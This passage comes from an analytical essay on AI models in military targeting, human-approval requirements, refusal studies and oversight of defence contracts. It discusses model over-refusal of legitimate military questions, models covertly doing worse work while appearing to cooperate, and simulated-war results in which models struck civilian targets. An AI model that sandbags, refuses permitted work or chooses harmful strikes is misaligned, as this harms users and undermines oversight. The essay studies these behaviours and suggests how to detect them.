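Defenders of the bans can reply that these rules forbid only the removal of the human decision. A rule that only a judge may pass sentence doesn't stop a clerk from summarizing the case. Amodei's statement refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. The directive explicitly allows weapons to find potential targets and point them out to an operator. An army that makes the first six requests is doing what these texts allow, so it hasn't evaded them.

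The reply is mostly right about the texts written for armed forces, but not about Anthropic's public policy, which does restrict some of the analysis. If the reply is right, the protection depends entirely on what the officer does. One of Amodei's reasons for the ban was that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on for "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". If the six permitted requests leave the officer nothing to judge, the strike complies with the ban but lacks the judgment that the ban was supposed to preserve.

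### The removal test

Whether the officer still has anything to judge is a question of fact. One way to answer it is to imagine removing the approval step and sending the software's nominations straight to the weapons. If the outcomes would never differ, the officer isn't deciding anything, even if the procedure requires approval.

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The approver rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. Here is how that compares with having no approver and with rejecting 30 nominations at random.

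| | No approver | 30 rejected by lot | 30 rejected by the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes | 100 | 97 | 80 |
| Right strikes | 900 | 873 | 890 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | 10% | 8.2% |

The approval is real, because it prevents 20 wrong strikes. Rejecting the same number of nominations by lot would change just as many outcomes but wouldn't make the remaining strikes more accurate. For an approval to be real, the approver's rejections must therefore fall on wrong nominations more often than random rejections would.

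Yet 80 wrong strikes proceed, each with a person's recorded approval. The approver doesn't change the outcome in 970 of the 1,000 cases, but under the directive, a person selected all 970 targets.

Under this test, a chain of permitted steps has removed the human decision if the approver never changes anything, and the ban has then failed in practice. The approver in the example still decides, so the defenders are right that nobody has removed the decision. But this approver stops only a fifth of the mistakes, and a rule that classifies weapons only as autonomous or not would put this weapon in the same category as one whose approver stops nine-tenths.

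### What the test can miss

A low rejection rate doesn't prove that the approver is a rubber stamp. Suppose an approver correctly rejects two of 1,000 nominations. If those were the only wrong ones, the approver caught every mistake, but if 100 were wrong, the approver missed 98. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so testing the approver requires a separate count of the wrong nominations. An army could get that count by reinvestigating a random sample from the original sources, or by planting known mistakes in an exercise.

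Approvers also affect which targets reach them. If analysts know that a commander will reject a target supported only by one old photograph, they may not submit it. The commander then rejects very little, but if the army abolished the approval step, analysts would start submitting the weak cases. A fair test would therefore have to estimate what analysts and software would nominate if everyone knew that nobody would check.

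Some rejections of "right" nominations aren't mistakes, because a commander may spare a lawful target out of restraint. Some people also want a human to decide even if the outcomes would be identical, because they care about responsibility or the dignity of those killed. The test can't establish whether a decision was human enough for them, since it shows only whether the decision made a difference.

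Outsiders can't run the test today, because no military publishes the necessary records. The Senate committee's text would require systems to record target selection data and logic, according to Liang. Kelly's bill adds the operator's actions, but it requires only enough detail for a review after an attack. A rejected nomination never leads to an attack, so the army might not have to record the rejections that show an approver is doing the job. The bill's proposed database of incidents would fill part of this gap by including cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. Both proposals also give work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department wants to cut by two-thirds.

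### Ekelhof's account of distributed control

The removal test concentrates on one person. Merel Ekelhof, who studies how militaries choose targets, argues that looking for control in one person misunderstands how militaries target. Ekelhof interviewed or held discussions with more than 50 practitioners and observed military exercises. Ekelhof made the argument in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, and in the journal article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

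The main example in the blog article is a routine mission with no autonomous weapon. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a package with a description of the target, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The kill chain then goes like this:

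- To *find* the compound, the pilot flies to the coordinates.
- To *fix* it, the pilot would normally confirm what it is, but in this weather relies on the aircraft's systems and on earlier checks by other people.
- *Tracking* takes almost no effort, because buildings don't move.
- In the *target* step, the pilot only has to load the coordinates, since intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the attack.
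- To *engage*, the pilot presses a switch at about the moment the computer suggests, probably without seeing the target.
- To *assess* the damage, the pilot may be able to report only whether the bombs hit.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyzes whether the attack is legal. If a timer released the bombs, they would land in much the same place, so the pilot would do badly on the removal test. But it would be strange to conclude that nobody controlled the strike, since other people chose the compound, examined the evidence, estimated the harm and approved the attack. Ekelhof calls this distributed control, and thinks the better question is how the military as an organization ensures human control over critical targeting decisions. Ekelhof warns that a rule based on a misunderstanding of current practice could even weaken existing law.

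This correction makes a quick final approval less alarming when several people have already carefully examined the target. It also means that software can reduce human control without changing the final approval.

Suppose five people handle each target in turn. The first matches the images, the second studies the vehicle's movements, the third ranks the target, the fourth reviews the law and the fifth approves the strike. Each independently notices 30% of the wrong targets that reach them, so about 17 of every 100 wrong targets get past all five. Now suppose software takes over the first four jobs one at a time and, pessimistically, detects none of the wrong targets.

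| People still checking | Wrong strikes per 100 wrong targets | Added by the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 17 | – |
| Four | 24 | 7 |
| Three | 34 | 10 |
| Two | 49 | 15 |
| Only the approver | 70 | 21 |

An official who looked only at the first change might accept seven more wrong strikes in return for much faster work. Each later change adds more wrong strikes than the first, though it removes just one person who notices 30% of mistakes. By the end there are about four times as many wrong strikes, even though the approver is as careful as before and none of these versions would count as an autonomous weapon.

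The removal test would mislead here if an official applied it only to the approver. Removing the approver adds seven wrong strikes when people do the other four jobs, but 30 when software does them. The approval seems more valuable in the second case because the other people who might have caught a mistake are gone.

Software doesn't have to perform this badly. If each of the four programs independently caught half of the mistakes, only about four of the 100 wrong targets would get past them and the approver, far fewer than with five people. But independence is hard to achieve when one model does several of the jobs, or when each program works from the previous one's output, as in the made-up strike.

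Ekelhof's account could include the people who design and test the software. Davidovic told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions matter more to the outcome as a system becomes more autonomous, so some control may move to them instead of disappearing. Developers can choose a threshold or require a warning when evidence is old. But they make these decisions months before the strike, so they can't notice that these two photographs show different trucks.

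A House bill from Representative Don Beyer, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would address part of this problem. For five years, a commander or operator using an autonomous weapon would have to verify any target with a second source, or with data that didn't come only from AI. The requirement doesn't seem to cover the hypothetical strike if the drone hits only the approved vehicle. Even if it did, the two photographs might count as suitable data because cameras took them, and the officer could then verify the wrong vehicle with the same pictures that had misled the software.

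## What a model could recognize from inside a request

In the hypothetical strike, the model compared the two photographs, which the officer never saw side by side. Whether the model could have recognized that it was helping to choose a target depends on what came with the request.

### What comes with a request

| What the model may have | What could point to a strike | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
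| Wording | "Engage", "hostile", "target" | A training exercise or a history essay |
| Type of data | Drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations | A search for missing people |
| Requested output | Coordinates precise to a few meters | A land survey |
| Connected tools | A function that sends tasks to a drone | The drone carries only a camera |
| Standing instructions from whoever set the model up | The users are a military targeting team | The team is studying an old strike |
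| Earlier steps | A ranking of vehicles, then a question about aircraft | The aircraft will only take pictures |

None of these clues is proof, but several together can be convincing. The connected tools are probably the best single clue, because a model needs a fairly accurate description of a tool to use it properly.

The model usually can't tell who will read its answer, whether that person will check it, or what the answer will trigger. The bans depend on these facts, and the model would produce the same ranking of trucks whether the ranking went to an officer or straight to a drone. Its standing instructions may include a promise that an officer reviews every result, but the model can't check whether anyone keeps it.

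### One request with two purposes

Suppose a model receives two satellite images of a river crossing, taken six hours apart, with a request to find every truck, match the trucks that appear in both, and list their positions and directions of travel. A relief agency could send this after a flood to learn which roads its convoys can still use, and an army could send the same request and images because it wants to bomb some of the trucks.

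If nothing else comes with the request, the model cannot treat the two senders differently. Its answers may vary at random, but if it refuses the army 30% of the time, it also refuses the relief agency 30% of the time. Better training could change that percentage for both, but the model would need more information to refuse one more often than the other.

Even if the model learned that the sender is an army, for most of the bans it would still need to know that the work is for a strike and that no person will choose the target.

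### Missed contributions and wrongful refusals

A model can err here by helping with a strike that the ban was meant to prevent or by refusing someone whose work is allowed. Suppose 1,000 people send the truck request, and 50 of the requests feed strikes in which software chooses the target. Suppose also that a sign of a weapon, such as a connected drone, accompanies 60% of those 50 requests and 2% of the other 950.

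| What the model does | Forbidden contributions missed | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone | 50 | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 25 | 475 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 950 |
| Refuses when it finds the sign | 20 | 19 |

Without the sign, the model wrongly refuses 19 legitimate requests for each forbidden contribution it avoids, however often it refuses. With the sign, it avoids 30 forbidden contributions while wrongly refusing 19 requests in total. To avoid the last 20 as well, it would have to refuse 931 more legitimate requests, or about 47 for each. That might be justified to avoid helping with a nerve agent, but it seems excessive to avoid helping count trucks.

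The sign would be much less useful on a military network, where many legitimate requests also involve weapons. If it appeared in 40% of legitimate requests, the model would wrongly refuse 380 people to avoid the same 30 contributions. So a model can recognize military work most easily among the general public, but the hard cases come from armies.

### What an agent can see

An agent that runs the whole process has much more information. If one agent handled all seven requests in the hypothetical strike, it would have the original order, both photographs, the ranking and the connection to the drone. It could easily tell the strike from flood relief.

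The model might also be able to check whether the instructions to the drone wait for an officer's approval and how long each answer takes. If it submitted 200 files and each was approved within four seconds, it would have good reason to suspect that nobody was reading them. It could still be wrong, because the officers might have studied the targets earlier on another screen.

The wider view would help with mistakes too. Suppose the record of stops puts the vehicle in two towns 90 kilometers apart within 20 minutes, which would require a speed of 270 kilometers an hour. A model asked only to summarize the stops could point out the impossible speed, but an agent that still had the photographs could compare them again and perhaps find that there were two vehicles.

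But an agent that can see this much is also doing most of the targeting, and Davidovic thinks that arrangement leaves the least judgment to people. If an army divides the job among several agents, each one again sees less of it. In general, screening requests one at a time can miss a task that someone has divided among them.

### How models behave in simulated wars

A model may recognize what it is doing and still do it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 chose targets. All three models are old by late-2026 standards.

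Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 with each model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, de-escalation and strikes. Five of the strike options were against military targets, five against targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five against civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

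| Model | Crises with at least one civilian target struck | Civilian targets struck per crisis | Dual-use targets struck per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The list named the hospital and the refugee camp, so the models didn't need to infer anything. They could also have chosen something else every time.

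Even Llama 3.1 mostly avoided striking civilian targets. Six countries each taking three actions on each of 14 turns would make 252 choices per crisis, and picking at random would have produced about 42 such strikes. But a military planner who proposed bombing a hospital in only a few of 252 cases would still be dangerous.

The strikes also became more harmful over time. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty estimate based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because the models had a running summary of the crisis throughout, this rise is a reason to doubt that a longer history will automatically make an agent more careful.

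Drinkall doesn't treat the results as predictions of how models would behave in a real war. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and there were no human players to compare the models with. The ranking of the models is also partly uncertain, since the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance.

GPT-4o did much better on a written test of the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations. One question asks what limits an attack on a valuable target that would probably kill 15 civilians. GPT-4o averaged 95.4%, among the best scores, and the weakest model averaged 81.1%. Yet GPT-4o bombed civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's crises. A model can apparently pick the right rule on a multiple-choice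 test and still break it when its task is to win a war.

### How often models refuse military questions

Models almost never refused the questions in ARMOR 2025. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%. Two small models refused some questions about when soldiers may fire, apparently because the questions contained terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent", even though they were about following the rules.

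FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that soldiers might commonly ask and a model might treat as unsafe. Across 31 public models, refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% and GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%.

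The two studies' findings are compatible because the researchers chose their questions so differently. Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions to keep out violence, while the veterans looked for questions likely to be refused. Ordinary military work probably includes both kinds, so neither study gives a typical refusal rate. Both also tested publicly available models, which may behave differently from the versions on classified networks.

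Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' questions when it answered immediately and 83.3% of the same questions when it reasoned first, which suggests how unstable refusals can be. The extra refusals came from how the model interpreted the questions. The rates don't show whether it recognized real dangers more often or inferred dangers that weren't there.

Both studies treat refusal as a failure and use questions that are meant to be legitimate, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect refusal score. To measure how often a model answers requests it should refuse, researchers would have to include such requests, including some that look harmless until the model reads its connected tools or earlier steps. Drinkall's simulation doesn't measure this either, since it tests which targets a model picks, not whether it can work out what a request is for.

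### What a company can tell its model to do

Unlike a usage policy, a model-behavior document sets out how the model itself should respond, and the company uses it in training. A rule that works in a policy may not work in a behavior document, because the customer normally knows what the work is for and the model often has to infer it.

Microsoft published a draft of such a document, its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, in September 2026. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft bars models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, generating violent content or carrying out offensive cyber operations. The company had not yet used the draft in training and planned to guide its models with a revised version from 2027.

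KIRO 7's *Microsoft's new 'Humanist AI' rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026) describes the weapons rule more broadly, as a ban on helping to build weapons. Under either description, the rule doesn't seem to cover choosing a target for an ordinary missile that an army already owns. The rule on violent content might cover this, if a plan to bomb a truck counts as violent. But then it might also cover a lawyer's memo explaining why the bombing would be illegal.

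It makes sense to start with chemical and nuclear weapons, because a request for help making a nerve agent is dangerous whoever sends it. Whether a request to match trucks is dangerous depends on who sends it, and the model can't identify the sender.

The main aim of Microsoft's draft is to keep people in control of AI. According to KIRO 7, the draft says models should remain subordinate to humanity and under meaningful human oversight. This wording resembles that of the weapons bans, but it concerns control over the model rather than the attack. A model that ranks trucks on request and stops when told to is under human control in Microsoft's sense, even if the officer approves every truck without looking.

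### Refuse, ask, warn or flag

An open refusal is the clearest option for a model that suspects it is helping with a forbidden strike, because the user knows at once that the work isn't done and can go elsewhere. It suits cases with strong evidence, such as an order telling a drone to find and attack vehicles with nobody watching. Refusing the truck request would mostly stop people from doing permitted work.

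The model could instead ask who will choose the target, and what that person will look at besides the model's list. An honest officer can answer in a few seconds, and might realize that there is nothing else to look at. A dishonest one can lie, but has to make a specific false statement to do it. If another program sent the request, nobody may be there to answer, which is also useful to know. The model could hold the work until a person replied, but then a relief agency processing images overnight would also have to wait.

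Answering with a warning works better against errors than against forbidden purposes. The model could deliver the match and add that the photographs show no license plate and that similar trucks are common in the area. That warning could have saved the vehicle in the hypothetical strike if the officer had read it. But if the next program extracts only the coordinates, the warning is lost. Attaching it to each match, in a form the next program must pass on, would make it more likely to reach the officer.

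Flagging the request for review sends it to someone who may know more. On a classified network, that person would probably have to work for the military, since Anthropic, for example, can't read the military's prompts. The reviewer would also need time. In the military version of the earlier example, the model would flag 410 requests, of which only 30 would be forbidden. A reviewer who found nothing wrong 93% of the time might soon start dismissing flags without reading them.

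For most targeting work, asking seems the best of these responses. It is little trouble for a user whose work is legitimate, and it lets the model ask directly for the fact it lacks.

### When a refusal could cost lives

Suppose mortar shells are landing on a base, and a soldier asks a model to use radar tracks to work out where they were fired from. If the model refuses because the answer could help somebody kill the mortar crew, people on the base may die. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that when a soldier's question is legitimate, a model "must not refuse to answer". Johns and colleagues add that even rare refusals matter because they tend to cluster where the stakes are highest, such as in questions about when soldiers may open fire.

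An army can't plan around a model that helps one day and refuses the next because somebody typed "engage", which is a strong argument against surprise refusals. If the army knows beforehand that a model will never send a drone to search for its own targets, it can assign that job to other software or to a crew. Suppliers should therefore settle as many limits as they can before an operation and let the army test them.

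The argument is weaker as a case for never refusing. It assumes that the answer would be right and the question legitimate, and people under fire have the least time to check either. A quick answer that puts the mortar in the wrong courtyard could also get people killed. And the model could refuse just one task, declining to send the attack order but still giving the estimated firing position with its margin of error.

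### The danger of quietly worse work

A model could also appear to cooperate while doing the job badly. This is worse than an open refusal, because nobody knows to look for another analyst. If a model objected to a strike and matched the photographs carelessly, the strike might still go ahead and hit a different truck, so even someone who hopes the model will resist has no reason to want this.

The nearest evidence comes from FitzGerald and colleagues, who counted "deflections" separately from refusals. In a deflection, the model gives a vague, general answer or changes the subject without openly refusing. Deflection rates on the veterans' questions ranged from zero to 21.3% (MiniMax M2), and Claude 4.5 Opus deflected 12.8%. A careful reader would notice these evasive answers, and they don't show that any model deliberately did poor work.

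The method would also have missed the more dangerous cases, because it would have counted a confident response with a subtle mistake as an answer. Software first searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model classified only the responses that contained one.

*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft rules forbid models from hiding their reasoning. This could help, because a model that decided to do a task badly and concealed the decision would break the rule, though somebody would still have to detect the violation.

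The truck request suggests a way to do so. Testers could take several hundred pairs of truck images for which they know the correct matches, and give each pair to the model twice, once labeled as flood relief and once as preparation for a strike. The images are the same in both versions, so the model should match the trucks equally well. If it openly refuses the strike version, the testers have learned where its limits are. If it accepts both but makes more mistakes on the strike version, an army shouldn't use it for targeting, and its supplier has a problem to fix, regardless of the supplier's view of the strikes.

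## What a policy could recognize from outside the model

The input to a model that matches trucks usually doesn't show whether its answer goes to an analyst or to a drone. The engineer who connected the programs knows, and so does the officer in charge of the targeting staff. A usage ban could rely on what they know instead of what the model infers, but its drafters must first decide how large a part in a strike counts as a contribution. Lawyers have faced this problem in rules on civilians who join the fighting, states that help other states, and factories that make dangerous chemicals.

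### Taking a direct part in the fighting

The law of war protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and they lose this protection only while they do so. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, an act has to meet three conditions to count:

- It is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
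- It causes the harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- Its specific purpose is to cause that harm in support of one side and against another.

Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* defines causing harm "directly" as causing it in one step. A soldier who fires a missile does this, but a factory worker who built the missile does not. Because a modern attack takes many people, the guidance also covers acts that would harm nobody by themselves. In a drone strike, the people who collect the data or mark the target take a direct part, as does the person who fires.

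Suppose people had done all seven tasks in the hypothetical strike. Matching the images, summarizing the stops and ranking the vehicle would probably count as integral parts if the staff were already preparing this strike. Choosing the aircraft and instructing the drone would count too. The translation probably wouldn't if the translator finished it days earlier, before anyone had an attack in mind. Whether the legal summary counts is arguable, because a lawyer who writes one may prevent the attack.

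Under this test, about five of the seven tasks would count as part of the strike. Anthropic's military terms, OpenAI's contract and the American directive generally permit all seven, as long as an officer picks the vehicle. A ban modeled on the Red Cross test would cover the ranking, which strongly influences the result, but not work that isn't tied to a particular operation, such as training the model or maintaining a target database for years. The ban would therefore not cover the old record of the compound in Minab.

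A more serious flaw in the analogy is that the Red Cross test governs whom an army may shoot, which is a good reason to keep it narrow. Some military lawyers think the one-step rule is still too narrow, because it can protect a person who assembles roadside bombs. A company deciding what to sell doesn't have that reason and could draw the line much earlier. The test also applies whether or not somebody else makes the final decision. An analyst who matches the images takes a direct part in the strike even if a general then studies the file for an hour, so the test can show that someone contributed to a strike but not whether the strike was autonomous.

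### Knowingly helping another state

A state that helps another commit an unlawful act shares responsibility if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it. The help needn't be essential, but it has to contribute significantly to the act. The UN's International Law Commission set out this rule in Article 16 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has treated Article 16 as existing law.

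Suppose one country's intelligence agency wrongly matched the two photographs for another country's army, which then attacked the wrong vehicle. If neither country knew of the error, the first is probably not responsible under Article 16. The attack itself may even have been lawful, since the law allows for honest mistakes after reasonable checks. The case for holding the first country responsible would be much stronger if its agency had learned that the army attacked every matched vehicle without checking, and had kept sending matches.

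This rule can cover the earliest tasks, including the translation, because it doesn't require a close link to the weapon. But it covers only help with unlawful acts, and a drone that chooses a lawful target by itself doesn't necessarily break any existing law. It also applies to states, not to companies. A company could promise in its terms to stop supplying a customer once it knows of a forbidden use, but that would give its managers a reason not to find out. A better clause would also apply when the company should have known, for instance because its engineers had reported that a drone was receiving the rankings.

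### Judging by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas, so an ink factory may own a barrel of it that would be illegal in a weapons program. The Convention also forbids helping anyone, "in any way", to do what it prohibits.

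A purpose test seems well suited to the request to match trucks in two satellite images, which a relief agency and an army could word identically. If someone made the request in order to carry out a forbidden strike, the test would cover it and the other six requests. Dividing the work among several suppliers wouldn't avoid the test, because each part would have the same purpose.

Chemical inspectors can use quantity as some evidence of purpose. If a small ink factory buys enough thiodiglycol to make ink for a century, they have reason to suspect another use. The nearest equivalents for software might be coordinates far more precise than a relief convoy needs, or results sent every few seconds all night. Counting copies of the software would be useless, since one copy can serve a single analyst or a whole army.

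The comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention is weakest on stated purpose and inspection, the two points that matter most for the bans. The Convention prohibits all chemical weapons, but an army may lawfully attack military targets, so it can openly give its purpose as "targeting" without revealing whether a person will choose the target. The Convention also gives inspectors the right to visit declared factories, while no outside inspector has a comparable right to visit a military's classified network.

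### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target, and whether it causes needless suffering. The United States and Israel haven't joined the Protocol, but the US military reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

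States carry out these reviews themselves. They don't have to publish the results, and no international body checks the reviews, so outsiders often can't tell whether one took place.

Lawyers agree that software inside an autonomous weapon belongs in the weapon's review, but they disagree about targeting software that only advises people. The narrow view is that a "means" of warfare is something that does harm, and a "method" is a way of using it. A program that ranks vehicles harms nobody until soldiers act on the ranking. If it needed a review, maps, radios and spreadsheets might need one too. The broad view is that a program that determines which vehicles an army attacks has changed the army's method of fighting, perhaps more than a new missile would. If such programs were exempt, an army could review every missile it owns without ever reviewing the software used to choose their targets.

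The broad view is more convincing for ranking and nomination. A state could address the worry about spreadsheets by limiting review to software whose output it intends to use to choose or narrow down what it attacks. This would exclude a general translation program but include the image matcher once the army fed its results into the ranking.

Even then, reviewing each program alone could miss problems with the combination. Suppose reviewers separately approve four programs, each of which makes an error in 5% of files. If the errors are independent, 81% of files pass through all four without an error (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the other 19% contain at least one. The army then has a system with a 19% error rate that no reviewer approved. Updates cause a similar problem, because a review of one model may not be a good guide to its replacement. Under Hegseth's January memo, new models should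 reach the troops within 30 days of public release.

Reviewers would rarely find a ranking program illegal in all circumstances. A review would more likely be useful for the conditions it sets, such as a rule that staff may not use the program for buildings that nobody has checked in the past year.

### Records that could serve as evidence

Whichever test a policy adopts, somebody needs to know how the customer uses the software. Here is what five kinds of evidence could reveal about the hypothetical strike.

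| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Integration review | The ranking goes to an officer's screen and not to the drone | A connection that somebody adds later |
| Record of which systems receive an output | The false match went into the summary, the ranking and the legal file | Whether anyone read it critically |
| Approval and rejection log | The officer took 40 seconds and didn't open the photographs | What the officer had already seen elsewhere |
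| Limit on where the model runs | The model wasn't aboard the drone | What happened to its answers afterward |
| Engineers working with the customer | How the staff really use the ranking | Anything they aren't cleared to see |

An integration review takes place before engineers connect one program to another. The reviewer traces where each output goes next and notes whether a person has to act before it moves on. This would be particularly useful under the UN draft, because the reviewer could find an automatic link to the drone even if the army kept that link switched off. But adding a link may take only a few lines of code, so a single review at purchase would soon be out of date.

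Engineers could record where outputs go by giving each output a number and making every later program store the numbers of the outputs it used. After a mistaken strike, an investigator could work back from the drone's instructions to the false image match. Staff could also work forward from a false match when an analyst discovers one, and withdraw every file that relies on it. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab in 2019 had no such link to the official target database. An army would benefit from these records even if it had no interest in bans on autonomous weapons.

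An approval log is more useful if it includes rejections, the time spent on each file and the sources the officer opened. If officers opened the original images for only 15 of 500 approved targets, an inspector would have good reason to ask why. The low count wouldn't prove carelessness, because other staff might have studied the images first. Officers who know that opened images are counted could also open them without looking at them. A military has reasons to dislike such logs, since an enemy could steal them and a prosecutor could use them.

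Limiting where a model runs provides evidence of how it is used, as well as control over it. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, where the operator can count requests. If one account sends a request every five seconds around the clock, or 17,280 a day, the sender is a program rather than an analyst. The operator couldn't tell from the count whether the program was preparing strikes or sorting maintenance reports. If the model is aboard a drone that has lost its link, nobody outside can even count the requests.

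### Engineers inside the military

Biddle reports that a February 27, 2026, amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work within the military. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. There they may see how officers use a ranking, which is hard to learn from a contract or a count of requests.

It is less certain whether they could tell their employer. The Pentagon redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but they did not yet include the companies' contracts for classified networks.

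Anthropic seems to have had a similar arrangement. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's engineers helped run Claude on classified networks and could monitor queries, and that separate classifiers could refuse requests or flag them for later analysis. The blogger doesn't know whether the contract guaranteed this access or the Pentagon allowed it. But the district court in California found that Anthropic can't read the military's prompts. Both accounts could be accurate if the engineers saw queries inside the military's network but couldn't pass them on to the company.

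The Red Cross test affects whether the enemy may lawfully attack these engineers. According to the ICRC, contractors normally remain civilians, though working near armed forces exposes them to more danger. An engineer who repairs a login page at a headquarters isn't taking a direct part in hostilities, but one who adjusts the image matcher for that night's strike may be, and would then be a lawful target while the work lasted. A supplier therefore has a reason, apart from its usage policy, to keep track of what its engineers do.

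### What the July 2025 contracts provide for

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI include an "information sharing" provision, which looks like a natural way to report how the military uses a model. Biddle describes it as a two-way exchange. The companies also had to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers of their own future models. The stated aim was to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

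The company gives the military these forecasts, but enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons would require information from the military, such as a list of the systems that receive the model's output. Biddle found it unclear what oversight, if any, the companies have once the Pentagon uses their software. Amodei didn't know whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike, so either the exchange didn't cover such uses or the information hadn't reached him.

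One bill before the U.S. Congress would apparently have suppliers report worrying model behavior to the Pentagon, including deceptive behavior and "unauthorized autonomous action." These reports could help the military find faults in a model, but they wouldn't help a supplier find forbidden uses.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She wants independent assessments instead. Her objection is strong where a company would lose sales by reporting a danger, but it applies less to reports about how a customer uses the model, because the customer has more to hide than the company does.

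A contract could fairly easily require more, such as that the Pentagon give the supplier a list every three months of the kinds of system connected to its model, noting whether a person has to act before anything reaches a weapon. The list wouldn't need to include targets, places or prompts. Once lawyers had negotiated such a clause, other contracts could reuse it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from earlier AI purchases.

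### What outsiders can't see

Secrecy can make it hard to establish even what a contract forbids. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract that calls for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI may well be right about the final text, but if the government's own lawyer couldn't say with confidence which text was in force, outsiders have little chance of judging whether a particular use broke it.

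Members of Congress also have trouble getting information about these tools. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" and hadn't told Congress or the public how it uses the tools.

Classification also separates people who each have part of the relevant information. An engineer with a clearance may know that a model ranks targets but can't tell the company's policy staff, who know what the policy forbids but not what the military is doing.

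Resale can hide the end user from the model company. For example, a model company might sell access to a cloud provider, which sells it to a defense contractor, which builds it into targeting software for an army. The model company sees only the cloud provider. Its ban binds the army only if each seller includes the ban in the next contract, and any report of misuse has to come back through the same companies. The model company could ask those companies informally, but it may prefer not to after the Pentagon complained about an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor.

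Lawmakers could write rules that keep applying to the software through these sales. Another bill before the U.S. Congress covers any AI "used by, on behalf of, or shared with the Department", which seems to include a model the Pentagon gets through a contractor. The bill also defines a "designated commander" for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so there would be a particular officer to question.

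Using a separate supplier for each step may conceal the most. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified AI work with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. If the military sent each of the seven requests to a different one of these companies, one would see a phone call, another would see two pictures of a truck, and another would see a list of available aircraft. All seven could give an inspector complete and honest records of their work without knowing that there had been a strike.

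Whoever connected the parts knows how they fit together. That may be the army's own engineers or the main contractor, as Palantir is for Maven. A policy that places its reporting duties on whoever connects the parts would need the cooperation of one organization instead of seven.

### The October 2026 audit

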